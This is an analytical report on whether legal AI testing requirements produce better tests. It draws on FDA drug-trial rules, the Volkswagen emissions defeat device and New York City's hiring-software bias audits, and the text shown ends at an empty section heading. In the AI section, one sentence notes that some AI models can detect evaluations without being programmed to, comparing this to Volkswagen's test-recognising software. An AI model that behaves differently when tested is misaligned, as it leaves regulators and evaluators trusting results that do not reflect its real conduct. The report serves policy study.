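# Laws that require AI testing, and whether they produce better tests

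## What a testing requirement is and how it could lead to better tests

A testing requirement is a legal duty to evaluate an AI system, to document the evaluation, or to let someone else check it. Such duties have multiplied in the past few years. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to evaluate them. In July 2026, Illinois enacted a law requiring large developers of frontier models, the most capable general models, to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. California followed in September with a scheme for approving "independent verification organisations", bodies it considers competent to assess AI risks, though developers there do not have to hire one. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) catalogue the American laws in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*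 and add that neither the standards nor the credentials for evaluators exist yet.

Governments are requiring AI tests before anyone has settled which tests are good enough. Supporters of these laws hope the requirement itself will lead to better tests. Opponents expect delay and expense, and doubt the laws will improve safety much.

### Terms

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or how it affects people, and its result is reported. For example, a team might give a model fifty hacking tasks and report how many it completes, or a hospital might compare doctors' diagnoses with and without an AI assistant.

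A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. GSM8K, for example, consists of grade-school mathematics word problems, and an answer is marked correct only if it exactly matches the reference answer. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K to distinguish three things that a single score combines: the phenomenon (multi-step mathematical reasoning), the task (answering the word problems) and the metric (exact match).

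Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, shows how a test can fall short. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. If accuracy on BBQ measured bias, its ranking should roughly match those from other bias benchmarks, but it looked more like those from reasoning benchmarks. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a commercial model. Low agreement between two tests is a good reason to examine them more closely, but it doesn't prove that either is bad, since their makers may define bias differently.

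An audit is an examination of a developer's claims, practices or systems against stated criteria. Reading a company's records to confirm that it ran the safety tests it promised counts as an audit, even if the auditor never uses the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that a serious audit of a leading AI company needs secure access to non-public information, because otherwise the auditor sees only what the company chose to show.

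A standard is an agreed written specification of how to test, build or manage something. For example, DO-178C sets out how to develop safety-critical aircraft software. The US aviation regulator accepts compliance with it as one way to get that software certified.

### Four kinds of duty

Laws differ in how much they let the company decide about testing. Some specify the test. For example, New York City's rules on hiring software prescribe the ratios that an auditor must calculate. The quality of the test then depends on how well the regulator chose it, and correcting a poor choice requires a new rule.

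Other laws require a test but let the developer choose it. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers to evaluate models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the Act offers little guidance beyond that phrase, so providers have to work out its meaning themselves, at least until it is clarified by harmonised standards (European specifications that providers can follow to be presumed compliant).

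Some requirements oblige developers to document and publish their test results, or to report them to a government. An executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most advanced systems to share their safety evaluations with the US government, until the Trump administration rescinded it in January 2025. Disclosure lets outsiders compare testing methods, but a developer can comply by honestly reporting a poor test.

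Finally, a law can require the developer to undergo an outside audit, as Illinois will. Its statute requires auditors to be competent and financially independent of the company, but it doesn't name a body to decide who qualifies.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) distinguishes testing from audit, certification and accreditation. Testing produces evidence about what a model does, while the other three check an existing claim or whoever is making it. An audit therefore can't fix a bad test. If a company measures bias with a benchmark that mostly tracks reasoning, an auditor can correctly confirm that the company ran the benchmark exactly as described, but that confirmation provides little evidence about the model's bias.

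### From a duty to a better test

The hopeful argument is a chain of four steps:

1. A law obliges companies to evaluate their systems, so they start paying for evaluations.
2. The money pays for new methods and for training people to use them.
3. Repeated use on real systems exposes the weak tests.
4. Standards bodies write down the tests that survive, and later laws cite the result.

Clark and Hadfield's *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) proposes an early version of this idea. Governments would require AI companies to buy regulatory services from private regulators, which would need a government licence and would compete for customers. The market is meant to attract money and talent to inventing better ways to regulate. Governments would set the outcomes that regulators must achieve and check that they do.

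The first step is fairly likely, because companies will pay for testing if the law leaves them no choice. Training evaluators takes longer. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which studied AI accountability, suggested in *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024) that market demand could show students that the field offers a real career. It also warned that demand for qualified, independent evaluators could exceed supply. If that happens, a government can relax its requirements to get more auditors, but the audits may be worse.

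Someone has to see many results to expose a weak test. Auditors who work with several developers can spot patterns and carry good practice from one to another, as Brundage and colleagues note. But Desai and colleagues could question BBQ only because they had scores from dozens of models on dozens of benchmarks. A confidential audit of one model would not have revealed the problem. Kalkar and colleagues want anonymised findings from many evaluations to go to standards bodies and policymakers. Without some such arrangement, a poor test could stay in use for years.

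Clark and Hadfield themselves doubt that existing standards bodies will manage the last step. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023, since updated), they complain that these bodies have answered the call for AI standards with management procedures. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, requires a business to adopt objectives such as fairness, assess its impacts and keep records, but the business decides how to measure fairness. The difficulty is political as well as technical. Everybody agrees that a steamboat's boiler should not explode, but people disagree about what makes a hiring decision unfair, and engineers on a committee have no special standing to settle the question.

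A deeper worry is that the companies paying for tests may not want hard ones. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Nine of them (11%) dealt with safety evaluations. The paper also examined whether reputation, regulation and usefulness gave the companies reasons to do more. Regulation gives a company a reason to develop evaluations that will satisfy regulators, and to do so in-house, where it can shape the test. This may be harmless, since insiders know technical details that outsiders miss, but it may also produce tests that look rigorous and are easy to pass.

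Hiring an outside evaluator only partly solves the problem, because evaluators who depend on repeat business have a motive to be lenient with the companies that hire them. Kalkar and colleagues note that before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that failed to get a top rating for its securities from one agency could try another. They propose that companies pay into a common fund, with an administrator who assigns the evaluator. Delaney and colleagues propose that governments and philanthropists support evaluation research regardless of how much companies contribute.

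They argue from incentives and do not document anyone weakening a test. The 11% figure is also weak evidence of how companies respond to law, because the EU's duties on general-purpose models applied only from August 2025, a year after the last paper in the sample.

### Which comes first, the standard or the duty?

Responses to NTIA's public consultation revealed a circular problem. Opponents said mandatory evaluations were premature. HRPA, commenting on AI in employment, wrote that mature and accepted standards for evaluating bias "do not yet exist". TechNet, a technology trade group, also thought it was too early to require independent audits, and the US Chamber of Commerce put the cost of an audit at hundreds of thousands of dollars. Others replied that this was small compared with the cost of developing the systems, and that companies have little reason to seek outside audits unless a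 law or a client requires them to.

NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) acknowledges the objections to a testing requirement but supports one, with qualifications. It argues that independent evaluations, where warranted, provide a check on false claims and create an incentive for "stronger evaluation systems". Critics would wait for standards before requiring tests, whereas supporters don't expect standards to appear until someone has to use them.

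More than two years later, the standards still don't exist. Opponents of compulsory audits can take this as proof that such audits remain premature, while supporters can answer that two years of largely voluntary testing didn't produce the standards.

Public money can also pay for new testing methods, so supporters overreach if they mean that only a legal duty can break the circle. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) announced an £11 million fund for new ways of checking AI systems and a consortium to build up a profession, without obliging anyone to buy the service. It is unclear whether £11 million is enough to matter. The government held back from certifying the checking processes themselves, because certification "may risk inferring consensus where it does not exist".

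Kalkar and colleagues suggest a middle course. Governments would start by requiring what they can verify today, such as an evaluator's expertise and quality controls, and add duties as methods mature. Evaluators would have to admit when no validated method exists for a question. This seems sensible, but it has a drawback that they say little about. At first, a company would need a qualified evaluator but not necessarily a good test, so the pressure to invent better tests would be weakest when the field most needs them.

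### Strict gates and loose ones

A testing law can forbid companies from releasing an AI system until it passes a test. A strict requirement will delay or block some useful systems, including some that were already safe. If the requirement is too loose, companies may pay for paperwork that protects nobody. Some economists argue that well-designed rules can prompt innovations that repay the cost of complying (the Porter hypothesis), but nobody can assume that a particular rule will do so.

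Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) observe in *Reality Check* that benchmarks help rule-makers set minimum thresholds but rarely define what counts as adequate performance for a given policy. If a model answers 80% of the questions correctly, someone still has to decide whether that is enough for a hospital.

Badly designed standards can also do harm. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), which examines audits of software that interprets DNA evidence, argues that such standards can lead to ineffective audits and then make them seem credible. US courts may consider standards for this software when they decide whether to admit its results, and one court concluded that the program it was considering met them. Weaknesses in the standards would then carry over into a criminal trial. Part of the remedy is to write requirements that describe something an auditor can observe, so that two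 auditors would agree on whether a company met them.

Stricter requirements don't reliably prevent empty paperwork, either. Brundage and colleagues warn that rigid standards can turn into box-ticking, while flexible ones let companies shop for a favorable opinion. They think demand can help the auditing market grow, but that demanding the impossible encourages corner-cutting. If no method can show what the law requires, companies will submit whatever resembles it. The quality of the test therefore matters a great deal to the trade-off. A test that separates dangerous systems from safe ones lets a government be strict while blocking fewer safe systems, whereas any threshold on a bad test will block some safe systems or pass some dangerous ones.

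### Why cause is hard to show

If tests improve after a government requires testing, the improvement may have nothing to do with the law, because research on evaluation was already growing quickly. Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 conference papers from 2018 to 2024 and found 2,189 that mentioned both benchmarks and language models, only 14 of them from 2018 and 2019. Part of the increase is due to several conferences entering the sample only in 2020, but the number of new benchmarks in their final selection kept rising every year to 2024. The spread of language models could explain most of that growth.

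The UK also has a market for checking AI systems, though no general law there requires AI tests. The UK government estimates that 524 companies were working in this market in 2024 and added about £1.01 billion in value. Laws could still be a cause, because British firms can sell to clients who face legal duties abroad.

A law that doubled the number of AI benchmarks without improving their quality would achieve little. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed in detail, only 16% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models, and barely half came with any evidence of construct validity (that they measure what they claim to measure).

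The timing of an improvement in tests can be misleading about whether a law caused it. Companies prepare for a law before it takes effect. Illinois's audits start about a year and a half after enactment, so the law could still be the cause of an improvement in 2027. Legislators may also act because promising testing methods have already appeared, so better tests may lead to a law.

Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) say in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that such questions are hard to study empirically because the answers depend on what would otherwise have happened. They instead built a simulation with AI developers, a regulator, funders and 51 groups of customers, and used it to study the effect of keeping test questions secret. Secrecy should stop developers from tailoring models to the test. In the simulation, it made scores match customers' satisfaction more closely on most benchmarks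 but less closely on a few. The researchers treat these results as hypotheses rather than predictions, which is right because so many of the model's settings were picked by hand. The results are still a reason not to assume that a sensible-looking testing rule will have its intended effect.

Real cases offer better evidence, though it is imperfect. A law is more likely to deserve credit for a new testing method if the method was designed to meet the law's requirement, if companies subject to the requirement paid for it, or if similar companies elsewhere that were not subject to it developed nothing like it. Anyone judging a testing law can start with four questions. Did the legislature, a regulator, a standards body or the company itself choose the test? Was a sound method available when the requirement took effect? What methods, standards or trained evaluators followed, and would they have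 appeared without the law? Did the law block or delay any products, and were they dangerous or useful?

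## Drug trials and car emissions: two older testing laws

Two testing laws are old enough to have produced clear results. Since 1962, American drug makers have had to prove that a new drug works before they can sell it. The requirement made controlled trials routine, but fewer new drugs reached patients. Car makers have had to pass laboratory emissions tests for nearly as long. Those tests were precise and repeatable, so Volkswagen was able to program its diesel cars to recognise them and run full emissions controls only during testing.

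### What counted as proof before 1962

In 1937 an American company dissolved a new antibacterial drug in a chemical related to antifreeze and sold the mixture without testing it on animals or people. The mixture killed more than 100 people. The next year Congress required companies to show the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe. The law didn't specify the tests or require proof that the drug worked. A company could start selling a drug if the FDA didn't object within 60 days, which the agency could extend to 180.

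Much of the evidence in these applications was close to worthless. *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, a history by the agency historian Junod, quotes former FDA chief counsel William Goodrich on how companies collected it. A company doctor would hand out samples and ask other doctors how they liked the drug. They sent back letters along the lines of "I tried it out on eight patients and they all got along fine." Such a letter can't show whether the patients would have got along fine without the drug. In the 1930s the seller of Banbar, a diabetes "cure" made of milk sugar and horsetail, had defended it in court with grateful letters from customers. Officials matched the letters with death certificates showing that the writers had died of diabetes. The seller still won, because the law at the time punished only deliberate fraud.

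A better method, the randomised controlled trial, already existed. In these trials, chance decides which patients get the drug and which join a comparison group. The British statistician A. Bradford Hill used the method to test streptomycin against tuberculosis, and published the results in 1948. The drug was so scarce that he could justify choosing patients at random. Random selection stopped doctors from giving the drug to their healthier patients and then crediting it with the recovery. Researchers also developed double-blind trials, in which neither the patient nor the researcher knows who is getting the drug. Drug companies rarely used these methods. Louis Lasagna, an expert in clinical pharmacology, told a Senate inquiry that adequately controlled comparisons of drugs were "almost impossible to find".

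### How the FDA defined an adequate trial

Thalidomide, a sedative popular in Europe, turned out in 1961 to cause severe birth defects. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept it off the American market under the 1938 law, but the company had sent samples to thousands of American doctors, who gave them to patients without saying that the drug was experimental. Congress responded in October 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris amendments, which required "substantial evidence" from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that a new drug was effective.

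"Substantial evidence" is a fairly low bar in American law, so the statute's force came from its words about method, which negotiators added in a last-minute compromise. According to Junod, the industry agreed to those words without realizing how much they meant, while a government lawyer saw immediately that "adequate" would give the regulator great power. Congress didn't define the words about method. Testimony had made clear that they meant at least a control group, random allocation and standard criteria for judging success, but experts and the FDA had to turn that into rules.

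For several years, companies learned what the FDA wanted mainly from letters rejecting their applications. The agency's staff avoided helping companies design trials because they feared that anyone who had helped could not judge the results neutrally.

The definition eventually came out of a legal fight over old drugs. The amendments required the FDA to review the effectiveness of every drug it had approved since 1938 on safety alone. In 1966 the agency gave this work to the research arm of the National Academy of Sciences, which set up thirty expert panels. The panels used evidence from manufacturers, the FDA and the scientific literature, along with their own experience, to rate each claim for each drug from "effective" to "ineffective". When the FDA tried to withdraw the first drugs that failed the review, courts blocked it, and the agency realized it might have to hold a formal hearing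 for every drug.

Herbert Ley, who ran the FDA's medical bureau and later the whole agency, backed regulations that finally spelled out what an adequate, well-controlled trial was. Under these rules, issued in 1969 and 1970, a company could have a hearing only if it was likely to produce positive results from at least two such trials. A trial could compare the drug with a placebo, another treatment, no treatment or the records of earlier patients, but studies with no comparison didn't count. The courts upheld the rules, and hardly any of the old research could meet them. By the end of 1971 the FDA had turned down dozens of requests for hearings. The review eventually removed more than 1,000 drugs and drug combinations from sale.

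It also trained the regulator. FDA reviewers published hundreds of critiques of the old studies. Robert Temple, who joined the agency in 1972, called the studies "inadequate beyond belief". Many had no written protocol, and almost none had a statistical plan. After that, companies began to submit trials with a stated hypothesis, an outcome chosen in advance and an analysis plan. Specialists founded the Society for Clinical Trials in 1978. The FDA became somewhat less reserved and worked with industry and outside advisers on guidelines for nearly 30 classes of drugs, including drugs for ulcers, depression and angina.

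The controlled trial existed before the law, and university researchers would probably have run more of them without it, since American funding for medical and scientific research rose from $161 million in 1950 to over $2.5 billion in 1968. But drug companies largely ignored the method for fourteen years after Hill's trial, and they adopted it once they could not sell a drug without it. The FDA also wrote its definition and its guidelines for each class of drug to apply the law. There is therefore a strong case that the law spread a good test, but AI regulators often don't have a good test to spread.

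### The missing drugs

American companies introduced far fewer new drugs after 1962. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted new chemical entities, which are drugs based on a compound nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

To work out how many would have arrived without the law, Peltzman built a model of demand. He assumed that companies want more drugs on the market when they expect doctors to prescribe more, and that each year they close part of the gap between the number they want and the number they have. The equation was:

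*nₜ = a + bXₜ₋₂ + cPₜ₋₂ − kNₜ₋₁*

Here *n* is the number of new drugs in year *t*, *X* measures prescriptions sold, *P* measures spending on doctors, and *N* is the number of new drugs already introduced since 1945. The two-year lag reflects how long development took. Peltzman fitted the equation to the years 1948 to 1962 and found that companies closed about two-thirds of the gap each year. Using figures for later years, the model predicted 41 new drugs a year, and he attributed the whole shortfall of 25 to the law.

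This goes too far, because the model uses only fifteen years of data and leaves out anything else that might have made drugs harder to discover or develop. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) lists other explanations. Companies might have used up the easy discoveries in the 1950s. Thalidomide might have made doctors and manufacturers more cautious, and the economist Stanley Lebergott thought thalidomide would have reduced the number of adventurous drugs even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". Better science had also made safety testing more expensive, and companies might have done the extra tests without a law.

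Researchers could separate these causes by comparing the United States with Britain, which had a strong drug industry and had suffered directly from thalidomide, but didn't require formal proof that a drug worked until 1971. Grabowski and his co-authors compared how many new drugs each country's laboratories discovered and introduced per dollar of research. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, that number fell to about a third of its earlier level in Britain and a sixth in the United States. They used the British decline to estimate what would have happened in America anyway, and concluded that regulation had multiplied the average cost of a new drug by between 1.8 and 2.3, which accounted for more than a third of the total increase in cost.

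This is better evidence than Peltzman's, but the comparison is imperfect. The researchers had only two years of British data from before 1962. The American law probably raised British companies' costs too, because they also developed drugs for the American market, and Britain had introduced its own safety reviews in 1963. These last two problems would make the estimate too low, as the researchers intended. The American law very likely caused a large part of the decline, but nobody has shown that it caused all of it.

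The FDA at first argued that the lost drugs weren't worth having and that the number of important new drugs had stayed about the same. That is hard to check because experts never agreed on which drugs were important, but most academic lists showed a decline. New drugs also made up a smaller share of sales. Those introduced in 1957–61 accounted for 20% of sales by the end of that period, compared with 5.5% for those introduced in 1967–71. The agency later relied more on the argument that researchers were running out of discoveries.

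Peltzman judged the value of the lost drugs by doctors' behavior. If companies had been misleading doctors about new drugs before 1962, sales of those drugs should have fallen as doctors found out, but on the whole they didn't. He also used American Medical Association evaluations, counting 16 of 80 new drugs from 1960–62 as possibly ineffective or poor value, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964–70. The share of doubtful drugs halved, which suggests some success for the law, but Peltzman argued that the difference could be due to chance and that the money wasted on bad drugs was small compared with the value of the good ones that never arrived. He estimated that lost value at $300–400 million a year, and the overall harm to patients as consumers as equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drugs.

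The weak point in Peltzman's argument is his trust in doctors' experience. Controlled trials exist because doctors often can't tell from their own patients whether a drug works, so steady sales are weak evidence that it does. The FDA's review found more than 1,000 ineffective products that had stayed on sale until then. Some were combinations of older drugs, though, and Peltzman's estimates of quality covered only new compounds. He also left most of the safety question to a separate study. His figures are good evidence that requiring proof has drawbacks, but poor evidence of how large the benefits were.

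The drug testing requirements also made American patients wait longer for new drugs. The Cato Institute's *Rx more regulation or better therapies* reports a University of Rochester comparison of nine areas of medicine from January 1962 to March 1979. The number of new drugs available only in Britain was three to four times the number available only in the United States. Of the drugs that reached both countries, about twice as many arrived first in Britain, often by many years. Some American patients must have gone without useful treatments as a result, though we can't tell how many from a count of drugs.

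The FDA later found ways to shorten the wait without abandoning trials. During the AIDS epidemic it let some patients take experimental drugs outside the usual blinded trials, but it refused to open trials to every patient who wanted to join, because that would have made the trials less likely to show whether the drugs worked. It also made more use of surrogate endpoints, such as lower cholesterol, which suggest that a drug will help before a trial can show that it prevents heart attacks. In 1992 new rules let the FDA approve some drugs faster based on surrogate endpoints. It usually asks for further studies after approval, since a drug can improve the measurement without improving the patient's health.

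### Cars that recognised the test

Emissions rules leave the manufacturer much less choice. The regulator picks the pollutants, the limits and the driving pattern. In an official American test, a car sits on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds, called the FTP-75 cycle, and instruments collect the exhaust. Every car follows the same pattern, so the results are easy to compare. The weakness is that manufacturers know in advance what the car will have to do.

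Volkswagen took advantage of this. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explained in September 2015 that the company's software monitored the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. During a test on rollers, these readings follow a recognisable pattern, and the steering wheel hardly moves. The software ran the pollution controls fully when it detected a test, and switched to a setting that made them less effective on the road. American law already banned such "defeat devices", but the official test couldn't detect Volkswagen's.

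The discovery began when the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, gave West Virginia University a small grant to measure what European diesel cars emitted on American roads. The grant was about $69,000, according to slides by the university's team (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on five routes in California, including the highway from Ontario to downtown Los Angeles, city streets in San Diego and San Francisco, and a mountain road to Mount Baldy. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 km, to Seattle and back. They were mainly interested in nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help to form smog.

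| Car | Pollution control | Nitrogen oxides on the five routes, compared with the US limit |
|---|---|---|
| A | A trap that stores nitrogen oxides | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | Urea injected into the exhaust | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Urea injected into the exhaust | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain road |

The report didn't name the manufacturers, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identified the two worst cars as Volkswagens. Both had passed the standard laboratory cycle at a California state facility, emitting about half the limit or less. The road tests started with warm engines, which normally pollute less, so cold engines couldn't explain the gap. The team had also checked the cars for faults and found none. Car B met the limit on parts of the long trip, when it was cruising on flat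 highway.

Thompson and colleagues didn't accuse anyone of cheating. They suspected that part of Car A's problem came from the way it cleaned its soot filter, and they warned against drawing general conclusions from three cars. Volkswagen later recalled cars for a software fix, but California's tests showed that the fix achieved little. The company admitted to the defeat device only after regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesels without an explanation. The regulators' power to withhold approval thus helped expose cheating that the legally required tests had missed.

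An earlier scandal had helped make the road tests possible. In 1998 the American government settled with makers of heavy truck engines whose software had also allowed more pollution on the highway than in official tests. The settlements required the companies to test engines in use, and West Virginia University developed portable equipment to do it. The law therefore contributed to a better testing method, but only after companies had been caught getting around the old one.

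### Europe moves the test onto the road

European officials knew before the Volkswagen scandal that laboratory results were misleading. ICCT (2014) collected road measurements from 15 modern diesel cars over 97 trips totalling more than 140 hours. On average the cars emitted about seven times the European limit for nitrogen oxides. Nearly all the organisations that supplied the European data belonged to a European Commission working group that was already adding road tests to the approval rules before the scandal. The scandal put pressure on governments to finish adding these tests.

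The new test uses portable instruments on public roads. A trip lasts 90 minutes to two hours and must include city, rural and motorway driving, within set ranges of temperature and altitude. Traffic and weather vary, so software can't recognise the test just by looking for one fixed pattern of speeds. However, no two trips match exactly, and portable instruments are less accurate than laboratory ones.

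The EU dealt with this by allowing a margin. The laboratory limit for diesel cars was 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. From September 2017, new models could emit up to 2.1 times that amount on the road. The EU cut the multiple to 1.5 from January 2020, later to 1.43, and then to 1.1 for new models from September 2023.

Measurement error justified only part of the first margin. The rest gave manufacturers time to redesign their cars, during which people living near busy roads breathed the extra pollution. Still, as confidence in the instruments grew, the EU could reduce the allowance for error without failing cars that actually met the limit.

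### What changes when the product is AI

Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* (2025) draws lessons from experts on eight other fields: civil aviation, cybersecurity, bank stress tests, genome editing, medical devices, nanoscience, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals. Microsoft sells AI, so it has an interest in how strictly governments test it, but the paper's main observations are reasonable. Strict testing before a product goes on sale gives strong assurance, but it takes a lot of resources and adapts slowly, and early design choices are hard to undo. Europe's laboratory driving test for car emissions is a good example of slow change from outside the eight fields. Parts of it dated from 1970, and the EU began to replace it only in 2017.

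Slow rulemaking does less damage when the product stays the same. A drug approved in 1975 is still the same molecule, so its trials count as evidence today. A car model stays in production for years. But developers replace AI models within months, and they can change a model that is already in use. The FDA took about eight years to define an adequate trial after Congress asked for one. If an AI regulator took that long, even an excellent test might cover only systems that were no longer in use.

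The harms of drugs and engines are also easier to define than those of a general AI model. A company applies to sell a drug for a particular illness, so a trial can count how many patients recover, and an emissions test can measure nitrogen oxides in grams, an agreed unit. A general AI model might both write software and give medical advice. Microsoft finds closer parallels to AI in genome editing and nanoscience, where experts struggled to set general limits because the risk depends on the use. It therefore favours tests suited to particular uses, alongside tests of the underlying models. The FDA's history gives this approach some support, since one general definition of a good trial wasn't enough and the agency went on to write guidance for each class of drug.

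Microsoft's experts also raised a possible trade-off in pharmaceuticals between testing before sale and monitoring for problems afterwards. The Volkswagen case strongly supports doing both. The university could test an ordinary car on the road with its own instruments, without asking the manufacturer. Outsiders who test a leading commercial AI model usually have to send their questions through the developer's servers, where the developer can see them, and some models can detect tests without having been programmed to do so.

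## New York City's bias audits for hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law anywhere to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. Like car emissions rules, it prescribes a measurement, but unlike them it sets no limit on the result, so an employer can publish a very poor score and keep using the software. The law created a small auditing industry and led to more than 100 published audits. The audits provide little evidence about whether the software treats applicants fairly, and there is little sign that they led to better ways of testing it.

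### What employers must do

The city council passed the law in 2021 and left the details to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which also enforces it. According to DCWP's guide for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law covers software that uses AI or statistics to assess people for hiring or promotion. This includes early screening, but not searching a bank of résumés for people to invite to apply.

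The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under DCWP's rules, this means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies can therefore use the same program when only one needs an audit.

The employer is responsible for complying, even though another company usually makes the software. An independent auditor must have examined the software within the past year. The employer must publish a summary that states the source of the data, the number of applicants and the results for each group, and the number of applicants whose sex or race is unknown. It must also notify applicants who live in the city at least 10 business days before using the software. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

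### The impact ratio

DCWP took its metric, the impact ratio, from American employment law. An auditor first works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants that the software moves forward. The impact ratio compares that rate with the rate of the most successful group:

*impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate*

Suppose the software selects 60 of 200 men and 45 of 200 women. The selection rates are 30% and 22.5%, so the impact ratio for women is 22.5 ÷ 30 = 0.75. If the software gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Auditors calculate impact ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of these, such as Hispanic women. They may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

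A ratio of 0.75 would break the four-fifths rule, a separate convention. Under that rule, federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring method has a disparate impact, meaning that it disadvantages a group, intentionally or not. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb". An employer may be able to justify a ratio below 0.8, and an employer with a higher ratio may still be discriminating.

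Local Law 144 doesn't mention the four-fifths rule, but employers know that publishing a ratio below 0.8 could help someone sue them. The federal government may become less likely to take action against them. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that a June 2026 federal memo argued that enforcement based on disparate impact contradicts Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination.

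### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how many employers were complying in *Null Compliance*. They started with a list made up largely of employers that had recently hired Cornell University graduates, removed those far from New York, and drew a random sample of 391. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the employers' websites and job listings as an applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

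The researchers couldn't show that any particular employer had broken the law, even though many appear to have. An employer with no audit on its website might not use hiring software, might have decided that the law didn't cover its software, might still be looking for an auditor, or might be hiding a bad result. Outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell whether the rest are breaking the law, a problem the researchers call "null compliance." Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

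Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. That is suspiciously few, given that auditors interviewed for a companion study said many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, violate the rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. That may be a sensible legal strategy, since Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost much more. Employers with the worst results therefore have the strongest reason not to publish them.

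### How auditors got their numbers

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 auditors and other experts for the companion study, *Auditing Work*. The calculation was easy, but auditors struggled to get the data because the software company often held it and the law didn't oblige the company to cooperate. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor, and said the guidance on choosing data was so loose that a dishonest firm could easily pick rows that gave "stellar results".

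Some auditors guessed applicants' sex or race from their names, although DCWP forbids this. One client had no gender data and assumed that half its applicants were women, because about half the population is.

The interviewees also disagreed about what an auditor does. Some prepared clients for an audit, some did the calculations, some advised on reducing bias, and some certified that someone else had done an audit properly. DCWP doesn't approve auditors. It says anyone who works for the employer isn't independent, but interviewees reported that some employers had used another department of their own company for the audit. Two interviewees said that advising clients on responsible AI paid better than auditing, so a firm has a reason not to upset a client with a harsh audit. The newer audit laws for frontier AI have the same independence problem.

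### What the published audits leave out

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all the audits they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 by 11 auditors. Just over half (53%) had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier finding that low ratios were rare, because a single audit can report many ratios. Some low ratios may also be due to chance, since combining sex and race produces many small groups.

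Missing information about applicants is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the employer didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several audits those applicants far outnumbered the rest. The law requires the auditor to report their number but leaves them out of the ratios.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference these applicants could make. Suppose a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the software selected *s*, and there are *x* applicants whose group is unknown. If all the unknown applicants belong to this group, its selection rate must lie between two limits:

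*s ÷ (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (n + x)*

The lower limit assumes that the software rejected all the unknown applicants, and the upper limit assumes that it selected them all. In the example above, adding 50 applicants of unknown sex to the women would put the women's selection rate anywhere from 18% (45 of 250) to 38% (95 of 250). The men's rate is 30%, so the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.27.

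When the researchers applied this method to the audits that disclosed enough data, they found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. This is a worst case, since the unknown applicants can't all belong to every group at once. When the researchers instead assumed that unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

Using the median can also hide a disparity, because employers rarely interview everyone in the top half. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the official impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 16 of them are men, the women's interview rate is only 0.25 times the men's.

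Employers without enough past data may use test data instead, and 16% of the audit reports used it. DCWP set no requirements for test data, to allow "flexibility and development of best practices". In at least one case, the auditor used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores. Random scores will look fair on average whether or not the software is biased.

### The city barely checked

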